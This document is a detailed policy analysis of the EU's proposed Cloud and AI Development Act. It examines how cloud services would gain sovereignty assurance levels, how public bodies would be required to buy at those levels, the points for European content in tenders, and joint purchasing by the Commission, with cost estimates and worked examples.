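Many of the criteria require judgement, so a service's level would depend partly on who applies them. The European Commission proposes to divide this work between the provider, private auditors and national competent authorities, which would recognise cloud services and supervise their providers. One authority's decision would be valid throughout the EU, so a German company that wanted to sell to Spanish hospitals would need to apply for recognition only in Germany.

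### Self-assessment at level 1

Under Article 19, a provider seeking level 1 would check its own service and publish an "EU statement of conformity", taking responsibility for the result. It would then send the statement to its authority with "all the necessary evidence". The Act does not specify that evidence, because the list in Annex III covers only levels 2 to 4.

A small or medium-sized company's statement would count at once in every Member State, without an authority examining it first. The EU's usual definition covers companies with fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets. It normally includes the figures of linked companies, so a hyperscaler's small subsidiary would not qualify. The exemption would spare small European providers a wait of about four months, but it does not depend on ownership. A small Chinese-owned provider could state that no law makes it report software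 flaws early, and public bodies could buy from it until an authority intervened.

The exemption also leaves a gap in the central repository, the public list of recognised services that the Commission would run. Article 22 makes the authority that recognised a service responsible for registering it. No authority would have recognised a small company's service, so it is unclear who would register it. Small companies could file their statements with the authority, which would list them without examining them first.

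The Commission estimates that about 70% of public sector uses would need only level 1, so most would rest on a self-assessment. Larger providers' statements would at least go through an authority, but they would not be subject to the yearly review required for audited services.

### Audits at levels 2 to 4

For the higher levels, the provider would choose an independent auditor, pay for the audit and open its data and premises to inspection. The auditor would write a report with a positive or negative opinion. A negative opinion would have to include recommendations and a timeframe for meeting the criteria.

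Annex III of the European Commission's proposal lists the evidence auditors should ask for. This includes leases, utility bills and payroll records to confirm that a provider operates in the EU, and the street address of every site, including those that hold backups. Foreign-controlled providers should also keep a record of each foreign request for customer data and how they responded. Some of the evidence goes further than the criteria in Annex II, which requires a provider to be established in the EU. Under Annex III, auditors should also verify that its banking and accounting functions are exclusively in the EU. A subsidiary that used its American parent's accounts department might therefore pass with one auditor and fail with another. The Commission could standardise audit methods through delegated acts, although these might not be ready for the first audits.

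An auditor paid by the provider has a reason to be lenient. Article 20 would prohibit fees that depend on the result. It would also prohibit the auditor from selling the provider other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before and after the audit. An accounting firm could still sell unrelated tax advice, as long as this did not create a conflict of interest. A provider that received a negative opinion could hire another auditor, and the Act would not require it to disclose the first opinion.

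The best safeguard is that the competent authority would receive all the evidence, not just the auditor's conclusion. But it would need specialists who could challenge, for example, an audit of source code. No authority would have to approve auditors in advance. Recital 59 makes authorities responsible for "recognising the auditing procedure and framework", and the Dutch government's *Fiche 2* (2026), a position paper on the Act, describes their role in the same way, but the articles contain no procedure for this recognition. A licensing requirement for auditors would fill the gap but slow the start.

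The rule on changing auditors appears to contain a mistake. Article 20 would bar a firm from auditing a provider if it had audited that provider, or a connected company, under the Act in the previous ten years. Yet providers would have to submit their audit reports for review every year, and could use the same auditor for the review. If a review counts as an audit, the two rules contradict each other. If it does not, a firm that audited a service in 2030 could review it indefinitely, because recognition has no expiry date. But the firm could not audit a new service from the same provider until 2040, so a provider that launched ten services one after another might need ten auditors.

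The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has nearly identical rules but bars an auditor only after more than ten consecutive years. The Commission probably intended the same here, since the preamble refers to "firm rotation". Using that Act's wording would remove the contradiction, though ten years is a long time for one firm to check the same client.

### From application to decision

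Under Article 17, the authority would have 60 days from accepting an application to assess the evidence. If it was satisfied, it would send a draft decision to the authorities of all other Member States, which would have another 60 days to object or ask for clarification. If none did, the service would gain its level across the EU. Before rejecting an application, the authority would have to give the provider 30 days to comment.

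An authority that needed more information could pause the first 60-day period for up to 30 days, or longer if the type of information or exceptional circumstances justified it. The table shows the latest day for each step, assuming the authority sends its draft immediately.

| Step | Uncontested | Uncontested, 30-day suspension | Contested | Contested, 30-day suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority accepts the application | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 0 |
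| Authority finishes its draft decision | Day 60 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 90 |
| Other authorities finish their review | Day 120 | Day 150 | Day 120 | Day 150 |
| Authority maintains or withdraws its draft after an objection | – | – | Day 135 | Day 165 |
| Commission decides, if the dispute continues | – | – | No deadline | No deadline |
| Recognition | About day 120 | About day 150 | Open | Open |

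Providers would also need time for the audit and the cybersecurity certificate. They might also have to wait before day 0, because authorities have no deadline for accepting an application.

If the authority kept its draft unchanged, the objecting country could refer the case to the Commission for a binding decision. Neither the referral nor the decision has a deadline, so a government could use a weak objection to delay a rival to its own cloud industry. A request for clarification could add to the delay, because the authority has no deadline for answering it. The Commission plans 25 full-time posts for the entire Act, and a series of disputes could occupy many of them. A 60-day limit on the Commission's decisions would give providers some certainty.

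Applications that no country contests might be approved without close review. Recognition applies to individual services, so if Amazon or Microsoft sought it for most of its catalogue at once, the other 26 countries would have the same 60 days to review every application. Silence would count as consent, so authorities with few staff would probably allow most applications to pass.

The review would also spread sensitive information, because the authority would have to send the evidence to all its counterparts along with the draft. For a level 4 service that hosts defence data, that evidence could include network diagrams, backup locations and staff details. The confidentiality rules in Article 20 bind auditors but not authorities. Authorities could instead check most applications from a summary and inspect the most sensitive documents at the home authority's offices.

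### Supervision after recognition

After the yearly review, the auditor could confirm, update or revoke its opinion. Between reviews, a provider would have to tell the auditor and its authority "as soon as possible" about any material change that could affect its level. The authority would then decide whether to amend or revoke the recognition. Revocations would remain visible in the repository for five years.

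If Solvinity had held level 3 when Kyndryl agreed to buy it, it would have had to report the sale. Article 23 does not specify whether the duty would begin when the companies signed the agreement or when they completed the sale. Solvinity would not have had to tell its public customers, though they may need the most time to react. Requiring providers to tell these customers when they agree to a takeover would take little effort and give the customers months to prepare.

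A concealed takeover could expose another gap. Article 17 allows revocation if a provider supplied misleading information, but its original application might have been accurate. Article 23 provides for revocation after a notification, which the provider would not have sent. Article 26 lets the authority order the provider to end the infringement, and also allows inspections, questioning of staff and fines. But those powers apply where authorities need them for "their tasks under Article 17", and a provider could argue that this covers only recognition. Parliament and Council could avoid this argument by allowing revocation whenever a service no longer meets its criteria.

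Only the country where a provider has its main establishment could enforce these rules. Each provider would have a single supervisor, but also a reason to base itself where the authority is lenient. Microsoft and Google serve European cloud customers mainly through Irish companies, and Amazon through one in Luxembourg. Amazon operates its European Sovereign Cloud through a German company, which shows that a provider can set up a new service in a different country.

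The EU's data protection law has a similar system, and its record justifies some concern. In 2023 Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion only after the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, told it to add a fine to its draft decision. The Act would provide a comparable check before recognition, through objections and a binding Commission decision. After recognition, other authorities and the Commission could only ask the home authority to investigate. It would have two months to reply, not counting time spent waiting for further information, and could decide to do nothing. The Commission could still take the country to court for breaking EU law, but that usually takes years. It would be better to let the Commission make binding decisions in disputes about existing recognitions too.

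Eurosmart (2026), which represents the digital security industry, wants a permanent coordination group of the Commission and national authorities to exchange information and develop a common understanding of the requirements. It also wants more reporting on how public bodies use the levels. Either measure could reveal that one authority was unusually lenient, but neither would let the others overrule it.

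### Fines and compensation

Each Member State would set its own penalties. These would have to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" and take account of the provider's EU turnover, but the Act sets no minimum or maximum. If a provider with an EU turnover of €2 billion concealed a takeover, a country that caps fines at €500,000 could fine it at most 0.025% of that turnover, while a country with a 2% cap could fine it up to €40 million. Only the provider's home country could impose the fine, so this difference would give providers another reason to choose their location carefully. A common ceiling, like the one in EU data protection law, would stop countries from setting very low limits, though fines could still differ.

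Losing recognition might cost a provider with many public-sector customers more than any fine. But Article 24 requires penalties only for providers, so a careless auditor might suffer only damage to its reputation.

Customers could claim compensation for losses caused by a provider's infringement. A ministry that had to move its data because its supplier had concealed a takeover could claim the cost of moving. It would find it harder to value the harm done if a foreign government had read its confidential files. If the supplier reported the takeover properly and then lost its level, there would be no infringement, and the ministry would have to pay for the move unless its contract said otherwise.

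### What compliance would cost providers

The European Commission estimates that introducing the criteria would cost €336,077 over the assessment period, all of it for public authorities to adapt their tender documents. It assumes negligible costs for providers because the criteria are "voluntary in nature", but the Act makes a level compulsory for sales to public bodies.

A related estimate, for guidelines on applying the criteria, allows 20 working days for each provider to check its internal procedures. The total for up to 350 providers is €3 million, or about €8,500 each, including the time some would spend helping to write the guidelines. The Commission expects savings of €6.7 million because providers could reuse documents between tenders. Neither estimate includes audits or changes to the services themselves, so they cover the paperwork at most. According to the same assessment, however,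 sovereign services often need separate environments and redundant infrastructure, and proving compliance takes "significant legal and administrative efforts".

Providers would save mainly by needing only one audit for the whole EU, according to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026). This could help a company that would otherwise need certificates in several countries, but not one that sells only in its home country. The Commission describes most costs as one-off or transitional, although the audit would be reviewed every year. The yearly review would burden small companies most, because their exemption does not extend beyond level 1.

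### The gap at the start

Governments would have 12 months from the Act's entry into force to designate their authorities, and the purchasing duties would begin when that period ended. Article 17 would not apply before then, so larger providers could first gain recognition about four months later, or five if the authority paused the review period. Audits might delay recognition further at levels 2 to 4. Providers could prepare in advance, but an authority might refuse an audit carried out before the rules applied.

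Until month 12, public bodies could buy as they do now, and some might sign long contracts to avoid the new rules. From month 12 until the first services were recognised, they could buy level 1 services from small and medium-sized companies that had published their statements. For anything else, including every service at levels 2 to 4, they would have to rely on the Act's exceptions to the purchasing duty. For example, a ministry replacing its office software in month 13 might have to justify the purchase under an exception because no recognised supplier could yet exist.

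The calendar dates are uncertain because the Commission may have confused entry into force with application. It estimates that the act will enter into force in early 2029, but it gets that date by adding a year to the planned end of negotiations "for the measures to take effect". If early 2029 is actually the date of application, the gap would fall in the first half of 2029. Otherwise, it would fall in the first half of 2030.

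Parliament and Council could close the gap by requiring authorities to be in place and accepting applications six months after entry into force. The first larger providers could then gain level 1 around month 10. Levels 2 to 4 would probably take longer because auditors would first need detailed rules, so the purchasing duties for those levels should start later.

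## What public bodies would be allowed to buy

Articles 29 to 31 of the Act would set out who must use which assurance level. National governments would identify the public sector activities that contribute to "the preservation of public order", and those activities would need cloud services at level 2, 3 or 4. All other activities would need level 1. A hospital or town hall would therefore use the level its national government set, rather than choose its own.

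### How a government would assign the levels

Under the European Commission's proposal, every Member State and every EU institution or agency would have to carry out a risk assessment within a year of the Act's entry into force. It would repeat the assessment every two years, or sooner if necessary. For a government, the procedure would work as follows:

1. It identifies the public sector activities that use cloud services or will use them.
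2. It checks whether each activity belongs to a listed sector or area. The sectors come from the annexes to NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law, and include energy, transport, banking, health, water, public administration, food and research. The Act adds national and internal security, external borders, defence, justice and law enforcement.
3. It decides whether the activity contributes to preserving public order. If not, level 1 applies.
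4. If it does, the government assigns level 2, 3 or 4.
5. It sends the results to the Commission within three months and indicates where it departed from the Commission's method.
6. If an activity needs a different cloud service as a result, the move may take no more than 12 months.

The government would have to weigh how sensitive, critical and extensive the data are, including the risks to people whose personal data the service processes. It would also have to consider unlawful foreign access and disruption of the service, and how each would affect public order.

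Governments would have the most freedom in the third step, because the Act does not define public order. In EU case law, the term covers genuine and serious threats to a fundamental interest of society. *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, by the law firm Eubelius, gives law enforcement, transport and health as examples of sectors where an activity may qualify, though being in one of these sectors would not be enough on its own.

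### How far the Commission could intervene

The Commission would set the method for the assessments through implementing acts, which are detailed rules that a committee of national representatives votes on. The method would have to specify how governments use the highest level for their most critical activities, "including, but not limited to, defence". The Commission would gain this power only when the Act began to apply, just as the first assessments were due. Unless it published a draft early, governments would have to start without a common method.

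Each government would assign a level first, but the Commission could set a different one if it found the government's choice inappropriate. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reports that the assessment would remain within the competence of the Member States, which is true only of the first decision.

However, the power to overrule concerns the level that a government has identified for an activity, so the Commission might be unable to act if the government had left the activity out altogether. A government that wanted to keep an American supplier would be safer omitting the activity than giving it a low level. The preamble also describes this power as a power to adopt delegated acts, which Parliament could block, while Article 29 provides for implementing acts, which Parliament could not block.

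### What a public body could then buy

Article 30 would turn the results of the Article 29 risk assessment into purchasing rules, but its wording does not quite match Article 29. The assessment grades activities, while the purchasing rule applies to contracting authorities with at least one activity that matters to public order. Read literally, the rule would require a hospital with one such activity to meet at least level 2 for everything it buys, including a canteen booking system. The European Commission's impact assessment instead describes the measure as targeting "critical use cases, not individual public authorities". Bitkom's *Cloud & AI Development Act*, a summary of the German digital association's position, also calls for levels that reflect the sensitivity of each use.

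Article 30 does not clearly bind a buyer to its assigned level either. It requires such authorities to buy services at "level 2, 3 or 4", so a level 2 service would satisfy the wording even if the government had assigned level 4. A court would probably follow the preamble, which refers to the "appropriate" level, and Parliament and the Council could easily correct the article.

For ordinary activities, the duty covers the services that public bodies "use", which could include those under existing contracts. A town might break the rule on the first day because its email provider had not yet obtained level 1. The 12-month migration period would not cover this case, since it applies only to moves that a risk assessment requires. Article 30 is also limited to services that authorities buy "for their exclusive use", and it is unclear whether that includes a single service that a regional IT agency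 buys for 40 towns.

A contracting authority could depart from the required level in exceptional and justified cases:

- No recognised service can meet its needs, no reasonable alternative exists, and it has not caused the problem by writing the tender too narrowly.
- It held a similar tender within the previous year and received no suitable bids.
- Following the rules would force it to buy at disproportionate cost.

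Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) calls the exceptions to level 1 "very narrow". That is fair for the first two, but the third could be wide because the Act sets no threshold for disproportionate cost. An authority could use an exception without asking permission or reporting it. The main check would probably be a legal challenge from a competing supplier.

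The exceptions also release the buyer from the level requirements entirely. A ministry that could not find a level 4 service could choose an unrecognised provider, even if a level 3 service was available. Requiring buyers to choose a service at the next-best available level would prevent this.

### Four examples

| Activity | What the text fixes | What it leaves to the government | Likely result |
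|---|---|---|---|
| A town's email | At least level 1 | Whether the email service matters to public order | Level 1 |
| A public hospital's patient records | Health is a listed sector | Whether the records matter to public order, and which level they need | Level 2 or 3 |
| A national tax register | Central government belongs to a listed sector | The same two decisions | Level 2 or 3 |
| A military planning system | Defence is a listed area, and the method must cover the use of level 4 | Whether the system is among the most critical, and whether to use a cloud service at all | Level 4, or the military's own servers |

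NIS2 covers central and regional administrations but lets each country decide whether to include local ones. A town's ordinary email would therefore usually stay at level 1, which American hyperscalers can generally meet. The town's flood warning system could need a higher level, because the Commission's memorandum lists emergency management and disaster response among the services the assessments should protect.

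The case for protecting patient records is stronger, because they are highly sensitive and an outage could delay treatment. The amount of data also matters, so a government might assign level 3 to a national records system and level 2 to a small hospital. Article 29 covers only public sector activities, so it would not apply to a private hospital with the same kind of records.

For the tax register, the choice between levels 2 and 3 would decide whether an American-owned provider could compete. The case for level 3 is that the register covers most of the population, and a government that could not collect taxes would soon have trouble paying for other services. A government might still consider level 2 sufficient if the provider could show it could resist foreign orders.

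A government would find it hard to justify choosing level 2 for military planning, because the preamble says levels 3 and 4 are expected to be suitable for EU classified information. But the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each Member State, so the government might contest any attempt by the Commission to overrule it. It could also avoid the question by keeping the system on its own servers. The Commission estimates that 70% of public sector uses still run on public bodies' own premises, and Article 30 would not require them to move to the cloud.

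### Whether the Act would preserve the status quo

In Open Future's November 2026 report, Irion and the think tank's Zuzanna Warso say the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help build an open-source, interoperable European alternative. They argue that the Commission presents dependence on foreign providers as a sovereignty problem but addresses it with information security methods.

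The difference matters because a security assessment covers one activity at a time. It can show that a police database needs protection, but not that thousands of harmless purchases have together made the public sector dependent on three companies. In the Commission's example of a public water company, only the systems for monitoring water, responding to incidents and giving early warnings are candidates for levels 2 to 4. Billing, payroll and customer management would stay at level 1, although the company would be in serious trouble if it lost all of them at once.

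Warso and Irion object mainly to the public-order threshold, which they argue effectively excludes level 1 activities, about 70% of the total, from assessment against the factors in Article 29. The text of the proposal largely supports their argument. A government could consider those factors when deciding whether an activity contributes to public order. But the factors on foreign access and disruption themselves refer to effects on public order, so they are of little use for an activity whose failure would harm individuals more than society.

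NIS2 covers research organisations but not schools, so a database of pupils' health and behaviour would normally stay at level 1, however sensitive it was. But the Act's preamble lists education alongside healthcare as a sector that processes critical data.

The 70% figure is a forecast, and Article 29 does not limit how many activities a government may identify within the listed sectors. The Commission consulted three public authorities representing about 200 bodies, all in highly critical sectors, so the share at level 1 could be even higher across the whole public sector. The Commission checked its figure against France's SecNumCloud scheme, which it assumed covers 18 to 22.5% of public uses, with another 10% needing stronger protection. The result is similar, but the French criteria differ from the Act's.

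Warso and Irion also warn that the framework could cap sovereignty requirements instead of setting a minimum. The Commission's memorandum describes level 1 as a minimum, but Article 30 does not expressly let a public body demand more for an ordinary activity. If a town insisted on level 3 for its email, an excluded bidder could argue in court that the government had found no public-order reason for it. Warso and Irion want the Act to let public bodies require higher levels for reasons other than public order. This would protect authorities willing to pay for more, but it would weaken the Act's defence under trade law, which relies on public order.

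They would also make using several cloud providers the default, whereas Article 29 only requires governments to consider it. This could reduce dependence at any assurance level, but a small town might not have the staff to manage two providers. They would prefer an independent board of national authorities, rather than the Commission, to ensure that countries apply the framework consistently, because they consider the Commission exposed to geopolitical pressure. A board would be less exposed, but its members would come from the countries whose decisions it reviews.

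The European Commission replies that restrictions must be proportionate. EU law allows a restriction only if it goes no further than necessary, and according to the preamble, most public services "would not require the highest levels of assurance". Excluding foreign-controlled companies is easier to justify for a military system than for a library catalogue, and the risk assessments are meant to separate the two. This is a good argument against abolishing the threshold and requiring level 3 everywhere, but it does not explain why sensitive school records should be ineligible for more protection. Warso and Irion's fallback, a broad definition of public order, would cover those records if the list of sectors were also expanded.

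By the Commission's figures, levels 3 and 4 would close only about 10% of public uses to American-owned providers. All the providers the Commission consulted said their business plans for sovereign services depend on critical systems that are not yet in the cloud, rather than on replacing existing services. The Act could therefore bring European providers valuable new customers while leaving most current contracts with their current providers.

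### What switching would cost

ICLE has the opposite worry, that the Act would encourage governments to move more work to the highest levels, where there are no realistic alternatives. That could happen if officials feared blame for a data leak more than blame for a high bill. The Commission's impact assessment says governments would have to consider which services exist, but Article 29 does not list availability or cost among the factors to weigh. Article 30's exceptions account for both, but they apply to purchases, not to the duty to migrate.

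The impact assessment also states that none of the measures obliges a public authority to move an existing service. That contradicts Article 29, under which a public body "shall migrate" if the risk assessment requires it. The Commission presents its cost estimates as illustrations of what might happen in the normal course of business.

| Public body | IT systems | Systems to move | Cost over five years |
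|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized municipality | 200 | 60 | €4.7–6.0 million |
| National agency | 800 | 72 | €7.3–8.6 million |
| Large ministry | 1,500 | No number given | €16.6–18.6 million |

The municipal estimate is probably too high. It assumes all 60 of the town's cloud systems would have to move, including the 70% that need only level 1. If the current provider obtained level 1, only 18 systems would have to move, and the cost would fall to between €1.4 million and €1.8 million if those systems were of average size.

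For larger bodies, the deadline may be a bigger problem than the cost. The Commission estimates that moving a small application takes 50 working days, a medium-sized one 400 and a large one 1,000. With its assumed mix of applications, the national agency would need about 15,000 working days. That would take 14 people over the five years used in the cost estimate, or 68 people within the one-year limit in Article 29. A longer deadline, with the most sensitive systems moving first, would be more realistic.

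The Commission estimates total costs of €3–15 billion over three years from 2030 for 6,400 public bodies in highly critical sectors, counting only moves to levels 3 and 4. Agence Europe reported a lower figure of €620 million to €4 billion, which comes from a voluntary version of the scheme. The Commission expects public authorities to save €21–61 billion over ten years. A significant share of those savings would come from joint purchasing, which does not depend on moving existing systems.

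The Commission also describes two real applications, without naming the organisations that run them. One has heavy traffic and costs €2 million a year to run on a large commercial cloud. Moving it would take the equivalent of two people working for six months. The other is a database of 1.5 billion records with more than 100 million visits a year. Moving it would take about 8,000 hours, partly because the team is replacing proprietary software with open-source programs. These are modest amounts of work for such large systems, but neither application holds personal data or has to run without interruption, so they are a poor guide to the work of moving patient records or border control systems.

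Public bodies that have tried to switch have had mixed results. In 2025 the German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft's email software to an open-source system in about six months. In November 2020 France's health minister promised to move the Health Data Hub, which makes health data available for research, off Microsoft's cloud within two years, but it was still there in late 2025. Email would normally stay at level 1, while a national health database is a strong candidate for a higher level, so the systems the Act is most likely to move may also be the hardest to move.

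### How the rules could reach private companies

Article 31 would let private companies in NIS2's most critical sectors, such as banks, electricity suppliers and private hospitals, carry out similar assessments. The assessments would be voluntary, and a company that found a serious risk could keep its provider.

The Commission could make the assessments compulsory through a delegated act (Jones Day, *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*, 2026). It would have to consult the Member States and justify the step by "specific circumstances", which the Act does not define. A foreign government's decision to cut off a European bank's cloud service might qualify.

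The delegated act could also specify measures that companies must take to reduce the risk. Article 31 does not limit these measures, so they might include moving to a service at level 2 or higher. Public bodies would have up to 12 months to migrate and could use the exceptions when buying, but the article does not guarantee companies either of these. It is also unclear who would enforce the measures, because the Act's penalties apply only to cloud providers.

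Parliament or the Council could block the delegated act within two months, or five if either extended the period. This is a real safeguard, but they could not amend the text. Forcing thousands of companies to change suppliers is arguably too essential for a delegated act. Parliament and the Council could keep the power to require assessments but insist on a new law before any company had to switch.

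The Commission estimates that 25,600 private companies would spend a total of €486 million to €2.6 billion to add sovereignty risks to their existing assessments. That is roughly €19,000 to €100,000 each, for 20 to 110 days of work. The estimate assumes that every company takes part, which is unlikely while the assessments are voluntary, and excludes the cost of changing providers.

Companies might adopt the levels even where the law doesn't require it. In the preamble, the Commission expects regulated industries to copy the requirements that public bodies set, which would extend the Act's influence well beyond public purchasing. Some private firms would be legally bound from the start, because Article 30 also covers entities acting on behalf of contracting authorities with public-order activities. A company buying cloud services for a public hospital, for example, would have to follow the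 same rules as the hospital.

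## Points for European content, joint purchasing and shared public clouds

The assurance levels would limit which cloud services a public body may consider, and the body would then choose among those that qualify. For a town that needs only level 1, an American and a French service might both qualify. Articles 32 to 40 of the Act would influence that choice through award points for European content and a target for small firms. They would also let the Commission buy on behalf of national authorities and help public bodies share computing capacity they already own.

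### Which tenders would carry the points

Article 32 of the European Commission's proposal would require public buyers to reward "Union added value" in tenders for innovative cloud services and AI systems. Eubelius points out that this would apply regardless of the contract's value, so even a €20,000 pilot project would be covered.

The Act does not define "innovative". In its impact assessment, the European Commission excludes services that are "off the shelf, standardised or commercially available". The rule would then cover a custom-built AI system for processing benefit claims but not a standard email subscription. Much of what public bodies buy from hyperscalers is standard, so the points might never affect those purchases. EU procurement law already defines innovation as a new or significantly improved product, service or process, and Parliament and Council could refer to that definition.

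Buyers would have to assess four things:

1. how far the bidder strengthens the EU's digital supply chain, for example by using software or hardware designed or made in the EU;
2. how far it has integrated technology developed in the EU, including the results of EU-funded research;
3. how far the innovation needed for the service improves security of supply and helps to develop a European cloud and AI industry;
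4. how far the servers, storage and network equipment come from the EU or, if that is not feasible, from a third country that contributes to the EU's security of supply.

None of these criteria concerns who owns the bidder. An American company that writes its software in Munich could outscore a French company that runs American software on American chips. The criteria also overlap, since a server made in the EU could earn points under both the first and the fourth.

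The exception for third countries could cancel out much of the fourth criterion. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and has most of them made in Taiwan. Buyers might disagree on whether these countries contribute to Europe's security of supply, and so on whether to award the points. Nearly every bidder for an AI contract would offer similar chips, so the hardware points would often not distinguish between bidders, and the result would depend on software and research.

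The Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviewed an earlier version of the criteria, which favoured supplies from outside any country on which the EU depended, with a dependency threshold of 50%. The Board asked how public buyers would use and assess the criteria. The Commission responded by rewriting them around European content but did not add a scoring method, so two authorities could give the same bid very different marks.

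### How 15 points could change the winner

The preamble says buyers "could consider" giving Union added value at most 15 points out of 120, or 12.5%. Article 32 itself contains no number, although Agence Europe reported the weight as fixed.

Suppose a national employment agency wants an AI system that matches job seekers with vacancies. It allots 60 points to technical quality, 45 to price and 15 to Union added value. The cheapest bid gets all 45 price points, and the others get fewer in proportion to their price.

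| | Bid A | Bid B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €1,000,000 | €1,200,000 |
| Technical quality (maximum 60) | 54 | 53 |
| Price points (maximum 45) | 45 | 37.5 |
| Score without Union added value | 99 | 90.5 |
| Union added value (maximum 15) | 3 | 13 |
| Total | **102** | **103.5** |

Bid B wins even though it costs 20% more and is slightly weaker technically. If the two bids were equal in quality and only Bid B earned Union added value points, it could cost almost 50% more and still win. With 60 points for price instead of 45, that limit would fall to 33%. The suggested ceiling therefore caps the share of points but not the extra cost to the taxpayer, which depends on how the buyer weights price.

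Article 32 also requires the criteria to be "ancillary and not decisive in the award of the contract". Taken literally, this would forbid the result in the table, because Bid A would have won without the added-value points. But a criterion that could never change the winner would have no purpose. The more sensible reading is that European content may change the result of a close contest but not outweigh a clear advantage in quality and price. This fits the preamble, which says buyers should preserve the "primacy" of technical and financial criteria. Still, the company behind Bid A would have a good argument in court, so cautious buyers might give the criteria only two or three points to avoid a lawsuit.

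The EU's 2014 rules on purchases by utilities contain a narrower preference. If two bids for supplies are otherwise equivalent, the buyer must favour the one in which no more than half the value comes from products of countries without a market-access agreement with the EU. The rules treat prices as equivalent if they differ by up to 3%. Under a limit like that, Bid B would lose. Parliament and Council could add a similar cap on the price difference to Article 32. This would make the cost of the preference predictable and give courts a measurable limit in place of the word "decisive".

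In Brussels Signal's *Protectionist EU cloud rules will curb US big tech firms access* (2026), Dirk Auer of ICLE objected that a leaked draft would let governments choose domestic firms even when a foreign competitor was cheaper or more capable. The example shows that he is right about close contests. But a bid that trailed by more than 15 points could not win this way, and Article 32 would reward European software and hardware without making them compulsory. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission submitted proposal for a Regulation establishing a framework of measures* (2026) classifies the rule as a "preference margin", a term that usually means a price advantage for domestic bidders. The effect can be similar, although foreign companies could earn the points too. There is a separate dispute over whether the preference is compatible with the EU's trade commitments.

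MBB's *CADA Brief* (2026), written for Maltese businesses, warns that procurement teams could no longer award these contracts on low cost alone. This matters little for a novel AI system, since the cheapest bid may not work. Small authorities, especially those that seldom run such tenders, would find it harder to assess where a bidder's software and components come from.

The European Commission counted 1,043 cloud and AI tenders in the EU in 2024 and expects the number to grow by 8.6% a year until 2030. It estimates that compulsory criteria, together with national procurement plans and monitoring, would cost €147 million over the assessment period and save €6.5 million in administrative costs. These figures exclude the intended benefit of extra revenue for companies with more European content. The Commission argues that points from large public buyers would give providers a reason to invest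 in European technology, but it has not estimated how much they would invest. It calculated the costs before rewriting the criteria and kept the same figures afterwards because the costs are mainly for administrative work.

### A quarter of purchases for small innovative firms

Article 33 would have governments aim to award at least 25% of their cloud and AI procurement to innovative small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). Recital 68 describes a different aim, 25% of "procurement innovation procedures" for SMEs of any kind.

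The difference could be large. Suppose a government spends €100 million a year on cloud services and AI, of which €20 million goes through procedures for buying innovation. Measured by value, the target would be €25 million for innovative SMEs under Article 33, but €5 million for SMEs under the recital. Even if small firms won every innovation procedure, that €20 million would fall short of the article's target. The text also doesn't specify whether the 25% refers to the value or the number of contracts.

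The required reports would not show whether a government had met the target. Governments would send the Commission yearly figures on SMEs' contracts and those contracts' share of the total value, but only for procurement of innovation. They would not have to report which SMEs were innovative. Parliament and Council could fix this by using the same base for the target and the reports.

Governments would face no penalty for missing the target, but they would have to include plans for reaching it in their national cloud and AI strategies. They would also have to use the yearly figures to find out what keeps small firms from bidding and to design simpler tenders, for instance by dividing large contracts into lots. This may help more than the target itself. Without it, a government could reach 25% by buying hyperscalers' services through small resellers that it classified as innovative, and most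 of the money would still go to the United States.

### The Commission as central purchaser

A small authority has little bargaining power with a company like Microsoft and may not employ anyone who understands cloud contracts. The Commission can already run joint tenders with national authorities. Articles 37 to 40 would also let it act as their central purchasing body for data centre services, cloud services, software and AI systems. It could buy services wholesale and resell them, or sign contracts under which authorities place their own orders.

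The procedure would work as follows:

1. The Commission and at least two Member States sign an agreement on the practical arrangements.
2. A steering committee, with one representative from each participating state and the Commission, approves the strategic direction of each tender.
3. The Commission decides when to launch the tender, which procedure to use and who wins.
4. An authority that has joined the agreement buys under the resulting contract. EU law treats it as having met its own procurement duties.
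5. The authority pays the Commission a fee.

This would spare a town from running its own EU tender, which is probably the main attraction for small buyers. MBB presents it as an option for Malta to hand over procurement logistics. Joining would be voluntary, but the steering committee could require members to accept additional services, such as advice or invoicing. A city with its own purchasing department might then have to pay for help it doesn't need.

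Article 38 contradicts itself on who may join the agreement. One paragraph opens it to authorities "of participating Member States", but the next says that an authority's participation does not depend on whether its country participates. A Hungarian city could read the second paragraph as permission to join even if its government had refused.

A ministry might also avoid the points for European content by buying through the Commission, unless the Commission chose to apply the criteria itself. Article 32 binds "contracting authorities", which the Act defines by reference to the EU's directive on national procurement. That definition covers governments, regions and towns but not the Commission, which follows the EU's Financial Regulation. Article 30 explicitly extends the assurance levels to EU institutions, but Article 32 has no such extension.

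Large joint contracts could work against the target for small firms, because few small companies can supply hundreds of authorities at once. A framework contract usually fixes the suppliers for several years, while a dynamic purchasing system stays open to new ones. The Act would allow both, and would let authorities join a dynamic system late as long as their requests added no more than 50% to the planned purchases. The Commission could help small providers by preferring dynamic systems and dividing tenders into lots.

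### What the fees say about the scale

The European Commission expects joint purchasing to cost about €6 million a year to run, and expects to cover this with an average fee of 2%. An authority that bought services for €500,000 would pay a fee of €10,000, which would be worthwhile if the joint contract lowered its price by more than €10,000.

A 2% fee that raises €6 million implies purchases of €300 million a year. Forecast fees rise from €3 million in 2029, implying about €150 million of purchases, to €7 million in 2034, implying €350 million.

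That is a small part of public spending on cloud services. The EU's public sector uses 2.9 GW of computing capacity, according to the supporting study for the European Commission's impact assessment. About half is in public bodies' own data centres, which leaves 1.4 GW from outside suppliers, or 11% of the EU's 12.4 GW of commercial capacity. If public bodies also accounted for 11% of Europe's €61 billion cloud market in 2024, they spent almost €7 billion, and €300 million would be about 4% of that. This estimate is rough, because capacity is not the same as revenue and the market figure includes the United Kingdom. Joint purchasing would also cover software and AI systems, so €300 million would be an even smaller share of all the spending it could cover.

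The fee forecast does not fit the estimate of €21–61 billion in public savings over ten years. Agence Europe reported that the Commission expects much of those savings to come from joint purchasing, but the forecast implies purchases of only €300 million a year, or €3 billion over the decade. Even if joint contracts cut prices by 30%, they would save about €1.3 billion. Either the Commission expects far more purchases than its budget assumes, in which case the fee could be well below 2%, or the savings estimate is too high.

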